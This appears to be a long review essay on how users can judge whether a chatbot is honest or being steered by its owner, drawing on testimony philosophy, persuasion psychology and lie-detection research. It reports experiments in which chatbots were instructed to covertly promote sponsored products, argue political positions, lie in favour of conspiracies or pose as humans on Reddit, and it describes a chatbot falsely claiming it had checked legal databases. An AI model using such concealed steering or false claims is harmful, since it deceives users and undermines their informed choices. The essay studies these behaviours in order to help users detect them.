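A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because every expert a novice consults will repeat the biased view. For instance, chatbot makers might all prefer lenient regulation of AI. If their chatbots agreed that strict rules would be a mistake, the agreement would be weak evidence against such rules.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

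Suppose one heater in ten gets recalled, and a well-informed source with no stake gives the right answer 95% of the time. If this source says there was no recall, the probability of a recall falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose the company's chatbot would deny a recall whatever the facts, because the company wants to sell heaters. Its denial is worthless as evidence, so the probability stays at 10%. A denial would raise the probability only if the source were more likely to deny a recall when there was one than when there wasn't, and wanting to sell heaters doesn't by itself have that effect.

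Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and studies with drug company sponsors only 5% of the time. If both groups tested equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right, then 38 of every 100 company studies should have been unfavourable. Only 5 were, so 33 of the other 95 were too favourable and 62 were right. Even on these harsh assumptions, a reader who rejected all 95 would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The true distortion may be smaller, since companies may choose to sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to succeed.

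A speaker's interest in what listeners believe is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but also to take the speaker's admissions seriously. A drug company's rare unfavourable studies deserve more confidence than its favourable ones. Similarly, a chatbot's statement that a heater sold by its owner caught fire deserves more confidence than its praise for the heater.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman about laypeople's ability to assess scientific testimony. Anderson asks them to judge whether scientists have relevant expertise, whether they are honest, whether they respond responsibly to criticism, and whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus. Signs of dishonesty include funding from someone with a stake in the answer, as well as conduct such as fabricating data, misrepresenting opponents,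 or repeatedly citing research that doesn't support the claim. Anderson also gives an example of irresponsibility that laypeople can recognize without knowing any biology. A person insists that there are no transitional fossils, and when a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the person simply repeats the claim.

Anderson thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply these criteria to global warming, but that seems too optimistic as a general rule. Finding a consensus means reading surveys and reviews of the research, and there may be none for a new vaccine. A high school education doesn't teach people to spot fabricated data, and applying the criteria well in difficult cases may take expertise. But finding out who funds a source or opening a citation takes no scientific training, and these checks are the most relevant to motive.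 Bad citations are weaker evidence of dishonesty in a chatbot than in a scientist, because chatbots also produce them by mistake.

### Whether a machine can testify

All of this assumes a speaker, and most definitions of testimony require one who intends to communicate. Chatbots probably have no such intentions, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis (Bell, 2026), describes two ways of dealing with them. One is to introduce new concepts. The philosopher Ori Freiman does not count a chatbot's output as testimony in the ordinary sense and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that conveys a proposition, strikes people much as human testimony does and involves no human directly in its production. Bell objects that the new name doesn't help anyone decide when to believe the output. The category also has odd gaps. If a student generates several essays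 and submits one, a professor may learn something from it, but it might not count as AI-testimony because a human chose it.

Bell prefers to treat the chatbot as if it were a human witness and see which conclusions about human testimony still hold. A conclusion carries over if it depends on features that chatbots and people share and no known difference between them undermines the inference. Bell argues that a user choosing between two AI systems can therefore consider consensus, track record and bias, as with human experts. Bell treats one-sided gaps in the training data as the equivalent of a human expert's bias.

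This approach is sensible for judging reliability but incomplete for judging motive. Bell lists sincerity among the human properties that have no AI counterpart, so users should also treat the company as a witness whose testimony comes through the software.

Some philosophers think that human testimony calls for more caution than perception because people can lie and objects can't. Christopher Green replies that people also deceive with fake objects, and that a speaker could in principle be a reliable robot with no freedom to lie. Even if a chatbot can't lie, people may use it to deceive.

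### Magnus's five methods

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, tests five methods that people use to decide whether to believe what they read online, and finds that most of them work poorly on chatbots. Magnus concludes, much as a reductionist would, that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. The paper's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which could not search the web, although some rivals already could. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, note that Google's Bard searched when its training data lacked an answer. Many chatbots now search and link to their sources, which answers some of Magnus's objections better than others.

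Search helps users most when they judge a claim by the authority of its source. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only what people say, with no independent connection to the world. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked legal databases, which it had no way to consult. Magnus considers the objection that a language model trained only on games of Othello developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a general chatbot any such model is part of a larger model of discourse. But a partial model of the world may still be reliable on some subjects, and only testing can show which. Magnus also says that proper citation means consulting sources. A chatbot that finds a regulator's notice and links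 to it has done so, and the user can rely on the regulator's authority instead of the chatbot's.

Plausible style is still a poor guide to a chatbot's reliability. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they tend to learn the language and the knowledge together, but a chatbot can produce the language without the knowledge. Citations may even make this worse, since links look scholarly even when no one has checked them. Heersmink and colleagues add that a chatbot's conversational ease can itself encourage unwarranted trust.

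Judging a claim by its content works better for rejecting it than for accepting it. When Magnus asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, ChatGPT said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong. Magnus thinks users shouldn't be as quick to accept a plausible answer, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish a guess from an assertion. Artificial Analysis found that some current models decline most of the questions they can't answer, so this is less true of them. Judging by content is still weak against deliberate steering, because anyone who wants to mislead will choose a plausible claim. For example, most heaters have never been recalled, so a false denial of a recall sounds ordinary.

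Calibration means testing a source on subjects you know before trusting it on subjects you don't. This can fail with chatbots. ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument about risk in science quite well, but it got the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related but obscure idea, badly wrong. Magnus explains that with an ordinary source, it would be a coincidence if its reliability ended exactly where the listener's knowledge did. Search makes a chatbot more reliable on obscure subjects, provided it finds the right page. Search doesn't help with motives, because a steered chatbot is unreliable specifically on subjects that affect its owner's interests. Developers also keep changing their systems. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

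The last method, sampling, is to believe only what several sources say. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. This is true when the chatbots draw on the same web page, but it is too strong for questions of motive, because a rival company's chatbot has no obvious reason to protect this company's heater. Magnus then asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One good answer is that chatbots can now find those sources, but they also choose which ones to show. A chatbot could link to five genuine, accurate pages about the heater and leave out the recall notice, and a user who opened all five would find nothing wrong.

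## Which cues do people use to judge a source's motives, and do they work?

Someone who wonders whether a heater company is hiding a recall can look at who is making a claim about it, what they would gain from it and how the claim sounds. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people use such cues, mostly with human speakers. Only some of their findings apply to chatbots.

### The name on the message

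In an early study, viewers who thought an Army film was propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought its purpose was to inform, but suspicious people may simply be harder to persuade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, avoided this problem by giving Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, ended with the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students called trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did. Across four topics, opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones.

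In Hovland and Weiss's study, students learned about as much from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, answering 82% and 84% of factual questions correctly. The trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later that difference had disappeared. Net opinion change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people stop connecting a claim with its source before they forget the claim. Only 61 students completed all three surveys, so the figures are uncertain. If this explanation is right, a user who dismisses a sponsored recommendation today may find it convincing next month, and saving the sponsor's name with the recommendation would help.

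The students' own opinions also affected how fair the articles seemed. Among students who read an article from a trusted source, 72% of those who already agreed with it thought the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 50% of the rest. That gap is about as large as the effect of the source's name on students who agreed. So a chatbot's answer may seem slanted partly because of the user's own views.

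A trusted name is also easy to fake. In one experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, people rated the reliability of false headlines from invented sources. The average rating was 3.94 when the source looked credible and 2.43 when it didn't, a very large difference of 1.55 standard deviations. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites much smaller effects, 0.35 to 0.42, from a meta-analysis of source credibility and attitude change. The two measures aren't the same, but the experiment suggests that giving a site a respectable name is an effective first step in making a planted page believable.

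### Bias and dishonesty

A reader could distrust *Pravda* because its writers were misinformed about submarines or because they were lying, and Hovland and Weiss didn't separate the two. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) summarises a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken that did. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river in a small town. A lawyer running for mayor argued in a speech for a quick clean-up, even if it put the company at financial risk. Some participants learned whether the lawyer's earlier ties were to industry or to environmental groups. Others learned whether he was speaking to the company's workers or to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

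When a lawyer with environmental ties gave a speech in favor of cleaning up a polluted river, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view, a "knowledge bias". When a lawyer gave the speech to environmentalists, they judged him insincere and unwilling to say what he really thought, a "reporting bias". Both lawyers were less persuasive than one who defied expectations, for example by backing the clean-up despite his ties to industry. Listeners seem to consider what else could explain the speech. They learn little about the river if the lawyer's background explains what he said, but if his background should have pushed him the other way, the pollution itself becomes a more likely explanation.

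By the same reasoning, a chatbot that volunteers its owner's recall deserves belief, but people may not give it much credit. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Force of the Argument Source*, asked 1,600 Finnish adults and 225 students to rate political arguments from people who would gain from the proposal, people who would lose by it and people with no stake. Overall, participants rated arguments from people with no stake above those from people arguing against their own interests, and found the second group less credible. Earlier studies generally found self-interested speakers less persuasive than the other two groups, which did not reliably differ. People who argue against their own interests may lose credibility because an unexpected position can look suspicious. If a company manager calls for higher taxes on profits, listeners may wonder what the manager is really after.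 In the river experiment, by contrast, the pollution gave the lawyer an obvious reason to speak as he did.

In 2020, Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed that people can see a source as both biased and honest, and that seeing it as biased makes them find it less credible even if they don't doubt its honesty. For example, a grandmother who says her grandson is the best player on the team may believe it, but the coach would be unwise to rely on her opinion when choosing players.

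This distinction matters when a chatbot praises its owner's heaters too warmly. If the praise is an inherited skew, the chatbot resembles the grandmother, and the user should discount the praise without accusing the company of anything. Discounting all praise of the company's products can correct for a steady slant, but it won't work if the company is willing to have its chatbot deny a recall, because doubting the denial doesn't tell the user which model was recalled or when.

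People do seem able to correct for a slant. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars from their book prices and from the estimates of sources who had examined them. Some of these sources were friends of the buyer or the seller, and they differed in how much they knew about cars. A simplified version of the model that Birnbaum and Stegner used is

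$$\text{judged value} = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w\,(s-b)}{w_0+w}$$

where $s_0$ is the book price, $s$ is the source's estimate and $b$ is the correction for bias. The weights $w_0$ and $w$ are how much the judge relies on the book and on the source, and $w$ is larger for an expert.

For example, say the book price is $8,000, the seller's friend says $10,000 and the judge takes off $1,000 for the friendship. If the friend is an amateur whose opinion counts as much as the book, the judged value is $8,500, compared with $9,000 if the amateur were neutral. If the friend is a mechanic whose opinion counts three times as much as the book, the figures are $8,750 and $9,500. The friendship lowers the judged value by $500 in the first case and $750 in the second. Birnbaum and Stegner found this pattern in their data. Bias matters more in an expert because people rely more on what the expert says. The same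 would apply to a chatbot with a reputation for knowing a lot.

Noticing the bias is harder. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed 302 American adults a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had reduced violent crime in Kentucky, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. Participants' existing views on gun control predicted whether they still believed the claim and what they thought of the fact-checker, even though all had read that a non-partisan group funded it. In a second study, the researchers described the system as either 67% or 97% accurate, and existing views had less influence on belief in the claim at the higher figure. A good record on neutral questions may therefore protect a system from some unfounded accusations of bias.

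### When people think of a motive

People also have to think of a motive before they can allow for it. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people gradually learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. Once a shopper recognises "That jacket really suits you" as a sales tactic, they no longer take it as just a compliment.

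Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people readily use this knowledge when the salesperson's motive is obvious. When the motive was less obvious, shoppers busy with the conversation used the knowledge less than onlookers did and thought the salesperson more sincere. A chatbot user is usually in the shopper's position, thinking about which heater to buy while the chatbot replies. Rereading the conversation later, or showing it to a friend, brings the user closer to the onlooker's view.

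Some people are selective about when they suspect deception. In *Beware of vested interests*, participants read a claim for or against chocolate milk, along with a table of statistics that supposedly supported the claim. The claim came from an industry lobbyist, a speaker for a public health insurer or a university scientist. Participants who correctly interpreted the table suspected deception only when the lobbyist argued in favour of chocolate milk.

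On the web, people often rely on quicker rules. In 2010, Miriam Metzger, Andrew Flanagin and Ryan Medders, who ran focus groups with internet users, described a "persuasive intent" heuristic, in which people distrust information that seems intended to sell them something. This works reasonably well on a page covered in adverts because people can see them. But a chatbot can give a paid recommendation in the same plain paragraph as an unpaid one, and the heuristic then misses the hidden payment.

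The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described another rule, the machine heuristic. People who use it assume that machines are objective and have no agenda, so they become less suspicious. This is partly true, since a program earns no commission and has no career to protect. But its owner may earn money from every heater it recommends, and the heuristic leads people to consider the program's motives instead of the owner's.

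Not everyone makes this assumption. Amaddio and colleagues agree that automation suggests some independence, but their participants varied widely in how accurate they expected the fact-checker to be. They also cite a national survey in which Americans rated fact-checking labels from algorithms as less effective than labels from professional fact-checkers. Some users may therefore trust a chatbot too much, and others distrust it, because it is a machine, regardless of what its owner has done.

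### How people catch lies

If a company told its chatbot to deny a recall, the closest human comparison would be a lie, and people are poor at spotting lies from how a speaker behaves. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

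The judges took 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so the feeling that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. That would raise a 2% suspicion to 2.4%. The 54% accuracy rate is also a poor guide to everyday life, because experimenters usually make half of the statements lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of this practice. If only one statement in ten were a lie, judges with the same abilities would make about seven false accusations for every lie they caught.

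People often fail to spot lies because the real signs of lying are weak, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). Hartwig and Bond found that people's intuitions follow those signs fairly well, contrary to the usual explanation that people watch for the wrong ones, such as a speaker avoiding eye contact. They also found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). This association is likely to mislead chatbot users, because a fluent false answer will tend to seem honest, and a muddled one will seem evasive even if the system only failed to find the right page.

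Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Often the possibility of deception doesn't occur to them. This serves them well, because most people are honest most of the time. The triggers include an apparent motive to lie, behaviour that people associate with lying, contradictions within a story, a conflict with what the listener already knows, and information from a third party. Levine writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people catch almost no lies as they hear them unless something prompts them to think about deception.

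Chris Street explains the same trusting behaviour differently. In Street's account, people with no useful evidence about a particular statement make an informed guess, and "true" is the best guess because most statements are true. The two theories describe different mental processes, but in both, a specific piece of contrary evidence can change the listener's mind.

People report catching lies the same way in practice. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how. Most had found out through other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they knew, often days or months later. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites a combined analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues came from outside the liar's behaviour.

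People may be more likely to remember lies they discovered dramatically, so Sánchez and colleagues also had 25 students spend ten weeks reporting each lie as they detected it. The students reported 67 lies. They discovered 61% of these without having suspected anything, and only 43% within ten minutes of hearing them. Nobody checked that all 67 were lies. The method also can't count undiscovered lies that left no evidence, so it probably exaggerates how often evidence turns up.

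Not all studies agree. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) asked 70 students how they had caught lies, and the students still mentioned behaviour more often than outside information. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (2018) may help explain the disagreement. In that study, people asked about suspecting a lie mentioned nonverbal behaviour more often than people asked about discovering one. People may become suspicious because someone seems nervous, then settle the question with outside evidence such as a receipt or a photograph.

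Knowing a speaker's incentives can help people detect lies a great deal. In a 2013 experiment that Sánchez and colleagues describe, people who only watched the speakers were right 51% of the time, and people who knew only the speakers' incentives were right 97% of the time. People who had both were right 76% of the time, so watching the speakers seems to have distracted them from better evidence. But incentives can give 97% accuracy only if they almost completely determine who lies. A company's wish to sell heaters is much weaker evidence of lying, because honest companies want to sell heaters too.

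Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, recommends ignoring a speaker's manner and focusing on what they say. Interviewers should investigate first, then ask questions whose answers can be checked, and keep revising their judgment as they learn more. This advice suits chatbots well, because a user who has already looked at the regulator's website can ask about a particular model and year and immediately recognise a wrong answer.

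### What carries over to a chatbot

A text chatbot has no face or voice to watch, and it writes in much the same fluent style whether or not its answer is true. Its apologies and hedges reflect its training and instructions rather than a guilty conscience. Users lose little without facial and vocal cues, which barely help them judge other people. But they may mistakenly rely on substitutes, such as treating a polished answer as sincere or an awkward refusal as a cover-up.

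A confession from a chatbot is much weaker evidence than one from a person. Admitting a lie usually harms the person who admits it, so others have good reason to believe the admission. A chatbot loses nothing by replying "yes, my company told me to hide the recall", and it may say so because it tends to agree with leading questions.

Motive is still a useful cue if the user looks for it in the company and its sponsors. Like the participants in the chocolate milk study, a user can ask whether the interested party would want people to believe the claim.

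Outside evidence is the cue that transfers best from people to chatbots, but it proves less about a chatbot. Sánchez and colleagues give the example of Lucy, who tells her boyfriend that she has to study all weekend and then appears in a photograph of a Saturday night party. The photograph shows that her story was false and, if she repeats it after the party, that she is lying, because she must know where she was. A recall notice that contradicts a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the chatbot lied, since it may never have found the notice. Evidence of a motive, such as the company's instructions to the chatbot or an employee's account of them, may take months to appear. The chatbot may answer differently by then, so it helps to save a suspicious answer with its date.

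## How well do users notice when a chatbot is steering them?

Some users suspect a chatbot because its answers seem to push them toward something, even if they haven't caught it in a false statement. Researchers can test how reliable this feeling is by having a chatbot steer people and then asking whether they noticed.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, which most of them didn't know. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and people choosing freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

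Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3 235b. One version also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third tried to persuade people openly, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

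| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Books they named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

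People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with a search page, but nearly three times as often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly. Chatbots that concealed their persuasion were less effective, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance, and only about one in seven reported any bias.

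After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. For example, someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Under open-ended persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, for a score of 17.9%. The score is a strange measure on its own, because participants would have averaged 20%, higher than the actual result, if they had all reported bias and named a book at random. The reporting rate and the accuracy are more informative separately, and they show that people mostly failed to suspect anything.

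Those who did suspect the persuasive chatbot were usually right because the promotion showed in its wording. It used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and wrote about 67 more words on each. Anyone who compared two descriptions could see the difference. When the chatbot only put sponsored books first, the order was the only sign of promotion, and people expect a list to start with the best match. The few who reported bias there seem to have been guessing or expressing a general distrust. Their 37.6% accuracy is somewhat better than chance, but it comes from only 43 people.

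People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, rather than when it praised the sponsored one. Demonstrably false praise was rare. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this link doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choices. If they did, that would help explain why so few people noticed the steering, since a lukewarm sentence about an unfamiliar novel doesn't look like advertising. A heater company's chatbot could do the same by mentioning that "some owners find the fan noisy" whenever a rival's heater came up.

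Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of the book, once before revealing which books were sponsored and once after. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping the book fell only from roughly 38% to 33%. This suggests that many people were content with a choice the chatbot had steered them into. It may also reflect the low stakes, since a person choosing a $7 e-book has less reason to be careful than one buying a heater for a child's bedroom.

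### Adverts inside ordinary answers

People also miss adverts when they aren't shopping. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, seems to show that users can notice steering. When a chatbot answered a question about sleeping better by listing particular Amazon products, participants overwhelmingly recognised the list as manipulative advertising. Many also doubted a politically slanted answer about an election, and they quickly distrusted a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. But these were blatant cases, and recognition varied widely between tactics. Someone who asks about sleep doesn't expect a list of products. Steering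 is harder to notice when it takes the form of the help the user asked for, such as book recommendations given to someone who requested them.

### Labels and warnings

Disclosure, the obvious remedy, did little in the bookshop study. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 55.5% with the warning and labels and 61.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may have some effect. But they were not enough, because more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

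Only 39.9% of this group reported any bias, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, some participants may not have counted disclosed promotion as bias, in which case the 39.9% understates how many of them noticed.

A warning worked much better in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about housing policy or another political issue. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This short text reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. In the second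 experiment, also telling some participants which position the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. A "Sponsored" label discloses only that a product has a sponsor, while Orchinik and Rand's warning explained how the chatbot might mislead people. People also have political opinions to defend, but few have a reason to defend one unread novel against another. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately. Still, users would probably benefit more from knowing that a chatbot may undersell the alternatives than from knowing only that a product is sponsored.

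People who notice persuasion don't always resist it, and sometimes they shouldn't. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about 9 points even when they were told in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them. This warning did not detectably weaken the effect, but instructing the chatbot to persuade without evidence made the effect far weaker. People who know that a chatbot is trying to change their minds can therefore still learn from the facts it gives them.

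### Hidden persuasion in politics

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots in an eight-week study. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

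These figures measure changes of opinion, not how many people noticed the covert arguments. Users may have recognized them, but a simpler explanation is that the chatbot had few chances to argue, because it had to wait for the user to bring up the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to debate. That reasoning doesn't apply to shopping, where people ask for the advice that a sponsor wants to influence.

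Steering also seems to matter more than a model's default political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructing a model to argue for one side made it much more persuasive, while its default lean had no detectable effect on people who used it for information. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots hidden instructions to take a liberal or conservative position. In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed little-known policies with a chatbot and divided up a city budget with its help. They tended to move toward the chatbot's position even when it conflicted with their party's. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

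Covert persuasion can also go unexposed among people who enjoy arguing. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, which was necessarily false for an AI account. Some readers may have had private doubts, but the comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so a reader following one discussion usually had only one of them to judge. These readers also had a harder task than most chatbot users, because they didn't know they were dealing with a machine.

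### Why a steered answer can feel trustworthy

Users often judge an answer by qualities that have little to do with its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

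This may help explain the bookshop results, since the persuasive chatbot wrote more about the sponsored books. When it concealed its intent, the difference in length shrank from 67 words to 29, and its influence fell too. A long description should have been a warning sign, but most people probably took it as a reason to choose the book. Length isn't essential to persuasion, however. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the chatbot told to be brief wrote replies about half as long and almost certainly kept at least half of its effect.

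Whether a chatbot feels helpful is no better a guide to whether it is steering the user. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Some chatbots argued against the theory, and others argued for it, with permission to lie. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked it, and came away with more trust in AI. A correction afterwards reversed the effect on their beliefs.

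People may also do less to test what a chatbot tells them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. But arguing back can also test what the chatbot says. If a user objects that the heater must have had some complaints, the chatbot may produce the recall notice, or dodge the question in a way the user might notice.

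### Seeing bias that isn't there

People can also feel steered when they are not. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side, so at least one group must have been wrong. Psychologists now call this tendency to see coverage as biased against one's own side the hostile media effect.

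A milder version appears with chatbots. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans how several models answered contested political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and asked whether the answers were slanted. According to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, so part of the slant people perceived came from their own politics. But Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. Their answers are better evidence of a real slant than Republican complaints alone, because Democrats had less reason to object to it.

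A user who correctly notices a slant still learns little about its cause, and the slant may not serve anyone's aim. In late summer 2025, the raters placed Grok furthest to the left, although its owner, Elon Musk, is well known for his dislike of "woke" AI. If Musk had been successfully steering the answers, they would presumably have leaned right, so an inherited skew is more likely. Newer models have since replaced the versions rated, but the point still applies.

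People are also less likely to object to a slant they like. In the same study, Republicans thought better of Republican-slanted answers than other people did, and Democrats thought better of Democratic-slanted ones, although all groups preferred answers with no slant. Users will therefore tend to suspect steering too readily when a chatbot disagrees with them and too rarely when it agrees. Someone who likes the company's heaters might find nothing odd about a chatbot that only praises them.

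### The cost of distrusting everything

Telling users to distrust chatbots in general might protect them from steering they would otherwise miss, but it can also make them less receptive when the chatbot is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less effective at correcting the misconception. A politician who wants people to keep believing something false could therefore benefit from accusing chatbots of bias, whether or not the accusation is true.

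Research on news has found a similar drawback. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found the same side effect from fact-checks and media literacy tips in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

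A warning that makes users doubt every answer does the most harm when most answers are true. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are true, and a warning makes users 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one. Users then reject 95 more true answers and only 5 more false ones. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a false answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That may be the case when a user asks whether a heater could catch fire, but it is unlikely when they ask how much the heater weighs.

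Warnings don't have to be this crude. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning, with an estimated change of less than 1 point out of 100. But every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade someone, so they did not test whether people who read the warning would also resist a chatbot giving an honest, balanced answer. They say the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion needs further study.

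### How much the feeling is worth

The bookshop figures give a rough estimate of how much a feeling of being steered should count as evidence of persuasion. Every group used a system with some promotion, so the experiment did not measure a true false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the 10.7% of people who reported bias when the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 22.3% reported bias, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.1. A user with a 2% suspicion that a chatbot is trying to persuade them should raise it to about 4% after feeling steered. If the chatbot conceals its intent, the ratio is only 1.4, and the suspicion should rise to 2.7%.

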